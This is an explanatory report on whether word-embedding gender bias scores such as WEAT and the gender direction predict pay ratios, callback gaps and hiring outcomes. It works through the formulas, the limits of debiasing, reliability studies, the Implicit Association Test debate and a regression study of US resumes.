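# Do Word-Level Gender Bias Scores Predict Pay and Hiring Gaps?

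## What the bias scores measure and which gaps they might predict

A per-word gender bias score measures how much closer a word such as "engineer" or "nurse" is to male words than to female words, or the reverse, in a word embedding. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm learns these lists from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Developers have used embeddings in web search, resume parsing and many other language systems. Since 2016, researchers have computed bias scores from them to look for gender stereotypes.

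Anyone with an embedding and a few short word lists can compute a bias score in minutes, without data on any job applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires more of employers who screen candidates with software. They need a new bias audit every year, and the auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. A word-level score would be easier for an auditor to use, but it could replace those records only if it were linked to what happens to people.

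Researchers have suggested such a link for as long as the scores have existed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the score that researchers now use most in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the version that *Science* published in 2017, Caliskan and colleagues warned that résumé-screening software might absorb cultural stereotypes and produce prejudiced outcomes. Testing this requires measuring both the stereotypes in an embedding and the outcomes, then checking whether the two correlate.

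### From text to distances

Caliskan and colleagues analysed an embedding made with GloVe, an algorithm that counts how often words appear within ten words of each other and compresses those counts into 300 numbers per word. The training text was a crawl of the web containing 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), and the embedding has 2.2 million entries. Each spelling gets one entry, whatever its meanings, so the noun "man" and the verb in "man the station" share the same 300 numbers.

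Counting word pairs directly would be simpler than using an embedding, but the counts can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers leave the expected unsaid. Raw counts would therefore make "nurse" look like a male word. An embedding draws on all the contexts that "nurse" shares with other words, so it can place "nurse" near "she" even when the two seldom appear side by side.

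Nearness here means cosine similarity. Treat each list of numbers as an arrow from the origin; the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. With two numbers per word, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a product of 12 + 12 = 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles get 0 and arrows pointing in opposite directions get −1. Real embeddings do the same sum over hundreds of positions.

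### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues modelled their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time, and compares two sets of target words with two sets of attribute words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) measures gender bias in occupations by using stereotypically male and female jobs as the targets and male and female words as the attributes. In an unbiased embedding, "physician" would be as close to "woman" as to "man".

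Everything rests on a score for a single word w:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

If A holds the male words, a positive score means that w leans male. The WEAT test statistic adds up the scores on each side and subtracts:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y)

The effect size, which is the figure that most papers report, puts the same comparison on a common scale:

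d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Take "engineer" and "nurse" as the only target words, with these invented similarities:

| | he | man | she | woman | Male mean | Female mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | +0.10 |
| nurse | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.18 |

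"Engineer" leans male by 0.10 and "nurse" leans female by 0.18, so the test statistic is 0.10 − (−0.18) = 0.28. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.14, gives an effect size of 2, the highest value the formula can give. With one word on each side, though, the effect size doesn't show how far apart the words are. The standard deviation of two numbers is always half the distance between them, so the formula gives 2 whenever the first word scores higher than the second.

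The effect size becomes informative once the sets grow. If we add "plumber" to the male jobs with a score of +0.02 and "teacher" to the female jobs with a score of −0.02, the two means become 0.06 and −0.10, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.102. The effect size d falls to about 1.57 because the closest scores in the two groups are only 0.04 apart.

To compute a p-value, the test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words in total allow six splits, so the smallest possible p-value is one in six. The gender tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran have eight target words per side, which allows 12,870 splits. A tiny p-value means that the two word lists differ reliably in that embedding, but the calculation doesn't involve a sample of people.

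WEAT is also a relative measure. If 0.30 were added to both scores in the table, "engineer" would score +0.40 and "nurse" +0.12. Both words would then lean male, but the test statistic would still be 0.28. *ML-EAT* (2024) shows this happening with real embeddings in a WEAT on age. Young people's names came out as more pleasant than old people's names, though both sets were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. An auditor who wants to know about one word has to look at that word's own score.

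Caliskan and colleagues use a variant of the score to compare single words with facts about the world, such as the percentage of an occupation's workers who are women. It divides a word's score by the standard deviation of its similarities to all the attribute words. In the example, "engineer" becomes roughly +1.86 and "nurse" −1.95. The raw scores differed in size by almost a factor of two, but the new ones hardly differ, because the division makes the score depend more on how cleanly the male and female words separate than on how far apart they are. Two papers that report "the gender bias of a word" can therefore give noticeably different numbers for the same word.

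### The gender direction

The other common score comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" gives an arrow pointing from male towards female, and any occupation word can be placed along it. A single pair is noisy because words can have other senses ("man" can mean humanity, "grandfather" can be a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the difference arrows for ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of arrows varies most. That line is the gender direction, g, and a word's bias is its cosine with g.

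They then average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over all w in N

The vertical bars drop the sign, so a male-leaning "engineer" and a female-leaning "nurse" do not cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 the measure is a plain average, and at c = 0 any overlap with the gender direction counts in full. Choosing N takes judgement, because it should include words like "nurse" and "flight attendant" but exclude words like "brother" and "businesswoman", which are gendered by definition and should keep their gender association.

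The two families of score are closely related. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page of documentation for a fairness toolkit, works through the algebra. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, a word's WEAT score equals its dot product with the sum of the male embeddings minus the sum of the female embeddings, divided by the number of words in each list. For "engineer" that is (0.30 + 0.34 − 0.20 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.10, as before. So WEAT also has a gender direction, which it gets by subtracting the female embeddings from the male ones, while Bolukbasi and colleagues extract theirs from matched pairs. Papers are harder to compare because a positive score means male when WEAT lists the male words first, but female on a line drawn from "he" to "she".

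### Pay, callbacks and rankings

The pay ratio is women's median pay divided by men's median pay in the same occupation. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023), the study of US resumes behind this report's question, computes it from weekly wages. Across all full-time workers, median weekly pay in the second quarter of 2026 was $1,131 for women and $1,380 for men, a ratio of 82.0% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That figure reflects both pay differences within occupations and differences in which occupations women and men hold. The ratio varies widely by occupation. Among the most common occupations for men in 2025, it was 94.5% for software developers and 70.6% for retail sales workers (Institute for Women's Policy Research [IWPR], 2026).

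A factor associated with a higher pay ratio is associated with a smaller pay gap. A score that tracks the share of women in an occupation may be useless for tracking the pay gap within it. For example, women make up only 20.5% of full-time software developers, but their median pay in that occupation is close to men's.

A callback is an employer's invitation to the next stage after reading an application. To measure a callback gap, researchers send employers fictitious applications with matching qualifications but different names, then compare how often each group of names gets a callback. Kline, Rose and Walters did this with more than 83,000 applications in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* and reported the gender gap in percentage points. If 25% of the men's applications and 23% of the women's got callbacks, the gap would be two percentage points.

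The New York rule already defines an outcome measure for automated tools, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In an example from the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), for an impact ratio of 0.979. If a tool gives scores but doesn't select anyone, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. In the city's example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

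An impact ratio computed at the median can miss gaps higher in the ranking. Suppose ten men and ten women are ranked, with men in the first five places, women in the next five, and everyone else below. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top five meets no women. Anyone who claims that a bias score predicts "ranking gaps" therefore has to specify which part of the ranking they mean.

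### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

WEAT and the gender direction are intrinsic measures, which use only the representation. Extrinsic measures compare how a finished system treats different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) give hiring as an example in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They consider a classifier unfair if it wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men (a higher false negative rate).

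This test differs from the impact ratio, which doesn't depend on who was qualified. Suppose a tool rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men, but also selects 10 unqualified women and no unqualified men. It selects 80 from each group, so if the two applicant pools are the same size, the impact ratio is 1. The false negative rate is still higher for women, but an auditor can't calculate it without knowing who was qualified, which is often impossible to determine from hiring records.

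When no language system took part in the decision, pay ratios and callback gaps describe a labour market and are neither intrinsic nor extrinsic in this sense. A word score could still correlate with them because the embedding was trained on text from the same society, but that reason differs from the one that might connect an embedding to software built on it.

### What "predict" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "predict", which covers comparisons between quite different things.

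To test whether jobs with more gendered wording pay women less relative to men, an economist would compare occupations' bias scores with their pay ratios. Each occupation needs one score, which might come from its job title or from an average over the words on its workers' resumes. On the invented scores above, a resume with "engineer" three times and "nurse" once would average (3 × 0.10 − 0.18) / 4 = +0.03.

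Someone buying or auditing screening software has to compare systems. They could compute WEAT on the embedding inside each of twenty screening models, run the same resumes through all of them, and check whether the models with higher scores treat women worse. Katô and Miyao use "predict" in this sense when they examine whether intrinsic measures can forecast biased behaviour in the systems trained on an embedding. An easily computed score must predict outcomes in this sense before an auditor can use it in place of an outcome test.

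A job seeker cares whether a resume with more gendered wording fares worse than another applicant's resume for the same job when the same employer or tool evaluates both.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Even if occupations with feminine vocabulary have lower pay ratios, a nurse who rewrites her resume in masculine vocabulary has no reason to expect a raise, because nursing and engineering differ in many ways besides their words. The pattern also wouldn't show which of two screening models is safer to buy. The same score can also accompany different hiring outcomes for reasons internal to the scores.

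A word score can predict an outcome on its own but add nothing once other facts are known. Statisticians often measure how well a score predicts on its own by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. Suppose a word score alone accounts for 20% of the variation in pay ratios across occupations, women's share of each occupation alone accounts for 40%, and the two together also account for 40%. The score predicts pay, but it adds nothing to the prediction because women's share already accounts for the variation the score explains. Conversely, a score that predicts poorly on its own may improve a forecast once other factors are in the model. Minot and colleagues test their word score both on its own and alongside the type of occupation, the year and other controls.

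Neither check shows that changing the words would change pay. A score that predicts only when used on its own is useful for forecasting when the auditor has nothing better, but the US government already publishes women's share of employment by occupation for free.

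## Why the same bias score can go with different hiring outcomes

Screening software built on an embedding first turns a resume into numbers, then turns those numbers into a rating. WEAT and the gender direction describe only the first step. The hiring outcome depends on both steps, and two employers using the same embedding can turn its numbers into ratings in very different ways.

### A two-number illustration

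All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word instead of 300. The first is the word's gender association, positive for male and negative for female. The second represents job content, in this case how closely the word relates to software. A hiring system represents each resume by averaging the embeddings of its words. Men's resumes average (0.2, 0.5) and women's average (−0.2, 0.1), so men's wording leans male and men also write more about software.

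A screener multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights (1, −1), the average man gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the average woman gets −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. Here are four screeners that use the same embedding:

| Weights | Men's average | Women's average | Gap | Gap after setting the first number to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 for men | none |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 for men | 0.4 for men |
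| (1, −1) | −0.3 | −0.3 | none | 0.4 for women |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 for women | none |

An auditor who runs WEAT gets the same result for all four screeners because they use the same embedding. But their hiring gaps range from 0.4 in men's favour to 0.4 in women's.

The screener with weights (0, 1) gives no weight to gender association, yet it favours men by the same amount as the screener that uses only gender association. This is because it scores resumes higher for software content, and men's resumes have more of it. An employer may have a good reason for that preference when hiring a programmer, but it is harder to defend when hiring a receptionist, and the bias score does not distinguish the two cases.

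The last column of the table shows the effect of debiasing the embedding by setting the first number to zero for every word. Any audit along the gender direction then finds no bias. The (1, 0) screener loses its gap, but the (0, 1) screener keeps it. The (1, −1) screener treated the two groups equally before debiasing because its reward for masculine wording cancelled out its penalty on software content. Debiasing removes the reward but leaves the penalty, which creates a gap of 0.4 in favour of women.

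### When a score does carry information about the gap

Write m for the average of the men's resumes, f for the average of the women's, and w for the screener's weights. Then

gap = w · (m − f)

In the example m − f is (0.4, 0.4), and every figure in the gap column is that arrow multiplied by a different w. Now let g be the gender direction, scaled to length 1. Each arrow splits into a part along g and a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

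gap = (w · g) × ((m − f) · g) + (remainder of w) · (remainder of m − f)

Word scores measure only one of these quantities, (m − f) · g, the difference in gender association between men's and women's resumes. Since a resume is an average of its words, averaging the word scores gives that difference, up to scaling. The scores contain no information about the weights or either remainder. So they are a guide to the gap only if the weights and the group difference both align closely enough with the gender direction for the first term to dominate. Even then the sign can be wrong, as it is for the screener with weights (−1, 0).

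WEAT is even less directly related to the hiring gap. Responsibly shows that the WEAT test statistic is the dot product of two vectors, one from the female words to the male words and the other from one set of target words to another, such as from nursing jobs to engineering jobs. The hiring gap is the dot product of two different vectors, the screener's weights and the difference between men's and women's resumes.

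Scores and gaps may still be related in practice. When a developer trains a screener on past hiring decisions, its weights depend on those decisions. If the employers preferred men, the screener will tend to favour features common in men's resumes, which may include masculine wording. If most screeners were trained this way, embeddings with stronger gender associations might well go with larger gaps. Testing this takes experiments, because the algebra doesn't determine the answer. Many real screeners are also nonlinear, so the same word can help an applicant on one resume and hurt them on another. For those screeners, even the group averages aren't enough to calculate the gap.

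### What debiasing leaves behind

The illustration made debiasing easier by storing all the gender association in a single number, which a developer could delete. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender association in real embeddings is also confined to one removable part.

Gonen and Goldberg examined two debiased embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues made one by removing the gender direction from every supposedly neutral word in an embedding trained on Google News. Zhao and colleagues made the other by training GloVe to push gender information into the last number of each word's vector, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and labelled the rest male-leaning or female-leaning according to their bias before debiasing.

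In the first test, a clustering algorithm sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups using only their embeddings. Another test used the 5,000 most biased words. A classifier was trained on 1,000 of them to predict whether a word leaned male or female, then tested on the other 4,000. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Accuracy | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | GloVe, standard | GloVe, debiased |
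|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Much of the gender bias remains after debiasing because the distances between ordinary words barely change. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed another bias measure, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that lean male or female. Across a list of professions, the number of male-leaning neighbours after debiasing still correlated with the original bias at 0.61 in the Google News embedding and 0.79 in the GloVe one.

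They also ran WEAT on the debiased embeddings, using men's and women's first names instead of words like "he" and "she". Men's names were still associated with career, maths and science words, and women's names with family and arts words. All the results were statistically significant, though one only barely (p = 0.047). So the same embedding could pass a bias audit based on the gender direction but fail one based on WEAT.

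*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) offers a reason. It proves that, under idealised conditions, a suitable version of this debiasing is equivalent to training on text with no bias between the paired words that define the gender direction. The proof covers only those pairs, so an embedding debiased with "man" and "woman" may still show bias between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the vector from "man" to "woman" need not match the vector from "policeman" to "policewoman".

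It's hard to tell from the accuracy figures how much this matters for hiring. The tests used the most gendered words in the vocabulary, and a typical resume may contain few of them. The classifier also predicted a word's former bias score, not an applicant's gender. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a resume-screening classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour men from stereotyped cues without ever seeing anyone's gender, but they didn't build one. They did show that a classifier can still find those cues when the gender-direction score is zero.

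### Word lists and word frequency

Besides measuring something too narrow, the score can be inaccurate. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that WEAT can report a bias for a word that has none, because it uses cosines. A cosine divides by the lengths of both words' arrows, and an arrow's length depends on how often its word appears in the training text.

In another invented example, "door" has a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman", so it favours neither. The arrows for "door", "man" and "woman" have lengths 2, 4 and 5. The cosines are 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 with "man" and 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20 with "woman", so "door" is scored as male by 0.05. The problem disappears only if the male and female words are equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that common pairs such as "man" and "woman" are roughly equally frequent in most text, so the flaw is more likely to affect scores from less well-matched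 word lists.

The choice of words can reverse a result. In their tests, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female than "curtain" when they were "man" and "woman". Each test had only one word on each side, so the effect size was automatically the maximum and the p-value of zero was meaningless. A result based on eight words per side would be harder to reverse by changing the words.

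Published word lists are a better test. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 of them from 18 highly cited papers. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of two genres, romance novels and history and biography, and measured how close six lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words in each. The results were similar across lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could find a large difference with one list and none with another.

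Some of that variation is unsurprising given the words in the lists. One list begins with "woman", "girl" and "she", while another contains "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", which are jobs and roles that someone considered female. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so it would be associated with women in nearly any text. The review collections were also small, at 14 and 25 million words, but Antoniak and Mimno saw similar variation in a large pretrained embedding of Google News. Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier bias research, so a poorly chosen list can affect many later studies.

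The gender direction has a similar problem because it depends on matched word pairs. Antoniak and Mimno trained an embedding on 8,888 *New York Times* articles and found one dominant direction when they paired "man" with "woman", "he" with "she" and so on. When they shuffled the same words into different pairs, no single direction dominated. Nobody would pair gender words at random, but many other word lists have no obvious pairing.

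Training can also exaggerate the scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed an alternative measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which takes the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction and doesn't divide by the vector's length. They used it to compare the gender association in Wikipedia's text with the association in an embedding trained on that text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average size of the association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 stereotyped words it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and "nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05. Training therefore exaggerates the differences between occupations' embedding scores for the occupations with the strongest stereotypes.

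### Reliable scores and useful scores

Social scientists distinguish a measure's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results, from its validity, which is whether it measures what its users think it does. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this distinction into research on algorithmic fairness. One of its examples is an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability doesn't change that fast, so the model was unreliable.

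In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms, changing only the random numbers that start the training. Most words got similar scores across the 32 versions. Very low reliability was rare, but it was about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among frequent words. This is a concern for resumes, which can be full of uncommon terms such as the names of software packages and certificates. Scores were also mostly consistent across words within a topic, although maths words had consistent scores on a science forum and inconsistent ones on a history forum.

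Du and colleagues then compared three ways of computing a word's score: the difference in cosines that WEAT uses, RIPA, and the neighbour count from Gonen and Goldberg. The correlations between them ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, but agreement was low for most words on a stricter statistic that also counts differences in sign and size. Du and colleagues conclude that the three methods may measure quite different aspects of bias. Correlations that high are reassuring for a study that only ranks occupations from most male to most female, but less so for an auditor setting a pass mark, because a mark chosen for one formula has no clear meaning under another.

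None of those tests involved an outcome. The property that matters for pay and hiring is predictive validity, Jacobs and Wallach's term for how well a measure predicts other observable things that should be related to it but were not used to compute it. Height, for example, has some predictive validity for weight because taller people generally weigh more.

The condition about what went into the measure is easy to break. If a researcher picks stereotypically female jobs by women's share of each occupation, and then reports that the resulting score predicts women's share, the researcher has only recovered the input. Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence if nobody has validated either of them. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give a false sense of security, and that warning applies to the correlations between the three bias formulas.

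Their health-care example shows how a sensible-looking measure can fail. Some US hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on treating the same illness. Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

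Researchers who build bias measures don't always run the equivalent check. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of the gender bias that ranking algorithms convey, goes through the same list of validity tests but acknowledges that it can't properly discuss predictive validity without a user study. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator that embeddings contain the associations psychologists had found in people, and that researchers later turned it into a predictor "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

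### The record of the Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have already had this argument about the Implicit Association Test (IAT), on which WEAT is based. In the IAT, people sort words or pictures with two keys. Someone who is faster when "young" shares a key with "good" than when "old" does gets a score favouring the young. After the test became very popular, psychologists asked whether its scores predict how people treat each other.

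The first large meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), covered 122 research reports. It found that test scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions, compared with 0.361 for self-reported attitudes. The review covered much more than discrimination, though, and for attitudes and stereotypes about Black and white people the test had the higher correlation, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-report.

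Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, repeated the analysis for race and ethnicity alone. They found a correlation of 0.148 for the Black–white tests, an R² of about 2%, and called the IAT a poor predictor.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) defended the test in a reply, *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*. They found that part of the disagreement came from which results each side had counted. Oswald and colleagues had included many correlations that no theory predicted, such as those between a race IAT and behaviour towards white people only. Under the earlier review's rules, Oswald and colleagues' figure for the Black–white tests rose to 0.204.

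Greenwald and colleagues reply that correlations that look trivial can involve serious discrimination, especially when they affect many people or the same person repeatedly. They apply the standard of US regulators, who treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If an employer selects half of all applicants and the two groups are the same size, a ratio of exactly 0.8 means selecting about 55.6% of one group and 44.4% of the other. The correlation between group and selection is then only 0.11.

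The arithmetic is right, but the comparison confuses two different correlations. The 0.11 in the calculation is between an applicant's group and the decision, whereas the meta-analyses correlate a decision-maker's test score with that person's behaviour. Managers' scores could correlate at 0.11 with how much each of them favours men even in a firm whose overall impact ratio is 1, if those who favour men and those who favour women cancel out. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues maintained that IAT scores are not good predictors of discrimination.

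Greenwald and colleagues agree with their critics on one point: they advise against using the IAT to pick out individuals who are likely to discriminate. The correlations are small, and people who take the test twice often get noticeably different scores (the two sittings correlate at 0.5 to 0.6). They think the test is better suited to studying whole organisations, where individual errors average out. An auditor deciding whether to approve one vendor's embedding is closer to judging an individual, because there are no other embeddings to average over.

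*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), a later and much larger meta-analysis, combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants and found that the standard IAT correlated with behaviour at about 0.10. The results varied so much that Kurdi and colleagues expected correlations in this field to fall anywhere from −0.14 to 0.32. The median study had 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.10.

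Study design made a large difference. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies that set out to test the link, used the standard IAT with sharply opposed words, compared behaviour towards both groups, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. It was 0.02 in six studies that scored low on these features. Both sets are small, and they measured people rather than embeddings, so the figures don't carry over to WEAT, but the point about matching might. A general WEAT on science and arts words has little to do with how a system rates applicants for a warehouse job. A fairer test of word scores would take its target words from the vacancy and its outcomes from the people who applied for it.

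## US resumes and the gender pay gap

Minot and colleagues partly carried out such a test for the US labour market. For each occupation, they ran a WEAT with target words taken from workers' resumes and compared the score with the occupation's pay ratio. They also tried language divergence, which measures how far women's and men's word frequencies differ, regardless of whether any word sounds masculine or feminine. The WEAT score added nothing to their fullest model of pay. Divergence did add to it, but with the opposite sign to what they had expected.

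### From resumes to occupations

The company FutureFit AI supplied more than 200 million machine-readable US resumes. Each has fields for the person's gender, education and location, and for the title, employer, dates and free-text description of each job. Minot and colleagues took pay figures for 2005 to 2017 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes women's and men's median weekly earnings by occupation.

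People give the same job many different titles, so Minot and colleagues matched resume titles to the official classification, which has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. Each detailed occupation comes with four to ten example titles. They computed a text embedding for every title, averaged the example embeddings for each occupation, and matched each resume title to the nearest average. They kept a match only if its cosine similarity was higher than that of 99.9% of all pairings of titles with occupations. This threshold is looser than it sounds, because each title has 867 pairings, so the top 0.1% averages almost one per title.

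For each occupation, they then counted the words in the women's resumes and in the men's. Each data point in their regressions is one occupation in one year. If the published standard errors (the usual measure of a coefficient's uncertainty) are the ordinary kind, they imply about 600 to 700 data points, or roughly 50 occupations a year. The same occupations also recur from year to year, so the data points are hardly independent of each other, as with software developers in 2012 and 2013. The evidence on pay is therefore much weaker than the number of resumes suggests.

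### Measuring divergence

The divergence measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose resumes in some occupation contain only two words, "test" and "hardware". Three quarters of the words on women's resumes are "test" and one quarter are "hardware", and for men it is the other way round. The average of the two groups is half and half. The measure compares each group with that average:

JSD = ½ D(women, average) + ½ D(men, average)

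where D adds up, over all words, p × log₂(p / m), with p the word's frequency in the group and m its frequency in the average. For women this is

0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189

The men's figure is the same, so the divergence is 0.189. Identical word frequencies would give 0, and two groups with no words in common would give 1. In *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) interpret the divergence as the average amount of information that one randomly chosen word carries about which of the two texts it came from, so at 1 any single word would be enough to identify its text.

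Unlike a word score, the divergence depends only on how unequally the two groups use each word. Swapping the women's and men's frequencies in the example leaves it at 0.189, as does replacing "test" with "nurturing" and "hardware" with "dominant".

For scale, Minot and colleagues also computed the divergence between pairs of occupations, with both genders combined. Among the more common occupations, real estate appraisers and real estate brokers were the closest pair, at 0.037, and dishwashers and aerospace engineers were the furthest apart, at 0.498.

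### Building the word score

The total divergence is a sum of contributions from individual words, so the words can be ranked by how much they contribute. In the two-word example, each word contributes half. For each occupation, Minot and colleagues took the 50 words that contributed most from the women's side and the 50 that contributed most from the men's. They used these two lists as the target sets of a WEAT, with female and male terms as the attributes. They scored the words with the variant of Caliskan and colleagues' formula that divides by the standard deviation, using word2vec embeddings trained on Google News.

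This score compares the words more typical of women's resumes with the words more typical of men's. It doesn't measure how feminine an occupation sounds. Nursing could score near zero if female and male nurses' resumes differed only in the names of the wards they had worked on. Scoring the job title "nurse" would measure something else and could give a different answer.

### The regression results

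Minot and colleagues ran two sets of linear regressions, one predicting the pay ratio and the other predicting women's share of employment. The table gives the R² of each model.

| Predictors | Pay ratio | Women's employment share |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence alone | 0.130 | 0.007 |
| WEAT alone | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| Controls only | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Controls and divergence | 0.559 | 0.614 |
| Controls, divergence and WEAT | 0.559 | 0.649 |

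The controls are the year, the major occupational group, how concentrated the occupation is in each state, and either the pay ratio or the employment share, whichever isn't being predicted. The last two rows also include a second divergence, between an occupation's language and that of the rest of its major group.

WEAT alone accounts for about 6% of the variation in pay ratios, with a coefficient of −0.087. In the fullest model, its coefficient is 0.006 (standard error 0.014), and adding it leaves R² at 0.559. This estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.03, well away from the WEAT-only estimate. WEAT predicts women's share of employment better. It alone accounts for 19% of the variation, and adding it to a model with all the other variables raises R² from 0.614 to 0.649.

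Divergence has almost the reverse pattern. It is the best single predictor of pay in the study, slightly ahead of women's employment share at 0.100, but it barely predicts that share. Adding both divergence measures to the controls raises R² for pay by only 0.031.

Divergence has a positive coefficient in every pay model that includes it, so occupations where women and men write more differently have higher pay ratios, and therefore smaller gaps. Minot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They found men's resumes closer overall to official descriptions of each occupation's work, and expected women to be at a disadvantage where their language differed most from men's.

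The abstract partly reflects that expectation. It reports that 11% of the variation in the gap corresponds to language differences, and infers that women whose resumes resemble men's "may have greater wage parity". The 11% is an R², which doesn't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as language differences increase, so it can't support that inference. The inference also conflicts with the coefficient, which shows that greater differences go with smaller gaps, as the abstract's next sentence reports.

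### The 5.1 points, the $2,797 and the 11%

The regressions use the base-2 logarithm of divergence, which rises by one each time divergence doubles. In the model with all the controls except WEAT, the coefficient is 0.051, so an occupation with twice the divergence has a pay ratio about 5.1 percentage points higher, other things equal. The standard error of 0.010 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 7 points.

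The size of the change that a doubling represents depends on the starting value. An increase from 0.02 to 0.04 would be barely noticeable. With an increase from 0.25 to 0.5, the writing of women and men in the same occupation would differ about as much as that of dishwashers and aerospace engineers.

Minot and colleagues also express the result in dollars, as "an annual wage increase of $2,797 for the average female worker". This equals 5.1 points if men earn about $54,800 a year. The regression compares occupations, and nobody in the data received this increase. One occupation can have a higher pay ratio than another because its women earn more or because its men earn less, so converting the ratio into a raise for women assumes that men's pay stays the same.

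The 11% in the abstract probably comes from an older set of regressions. In an earlier version of the study, part of the doctoral dissertation *Gauge against the machine*, Minot (2022) used divergence instead of its logarithm and got an R² of 0.114. The later regressions with the logarithm give 0.130, so the abstract's figure should arguably be 13%, though the difference is unimportant.

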